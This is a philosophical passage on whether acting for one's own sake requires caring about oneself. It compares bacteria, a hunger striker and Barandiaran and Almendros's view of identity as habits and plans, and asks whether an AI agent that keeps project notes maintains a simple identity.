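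The agent might not mind being deleted, but presumably a bacterium doesn't mind dying either. If a thing must care what happens to it in order to act for its own sake, self-maintenance isn't enough, and the bacterium doesn't qualify. If all that's required is that some outcomes help the thing continue and others don't, a machine could qualify without feeling anything.

People don't always act to preserve themselves, either. Someone on hunger strike is endangering her own life, but she is clearly acting on her own. Barandiaran and Almendros can explain this because they think a person maintains an identity as well as a body. On their account, a person is also a network of habits, interests and plans, and the person's actions keep this network going. Their example is a philosopher struggling to get the lines of a paper right.

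If maintaining habits and plans can make an action one's own, a machine might not need anything like a metabolism. An agent that keeps notes on its projects and methods, and uses them in work that adds to the notes, may be maintaining a very simple identity of this kind. A critic can reply that the agent doesn't depend on this identity as a person does. A person who lost all her habits and plans overnight would hardly know how to go on, while an agent whose notes were deleted would probably just start the next task without them.
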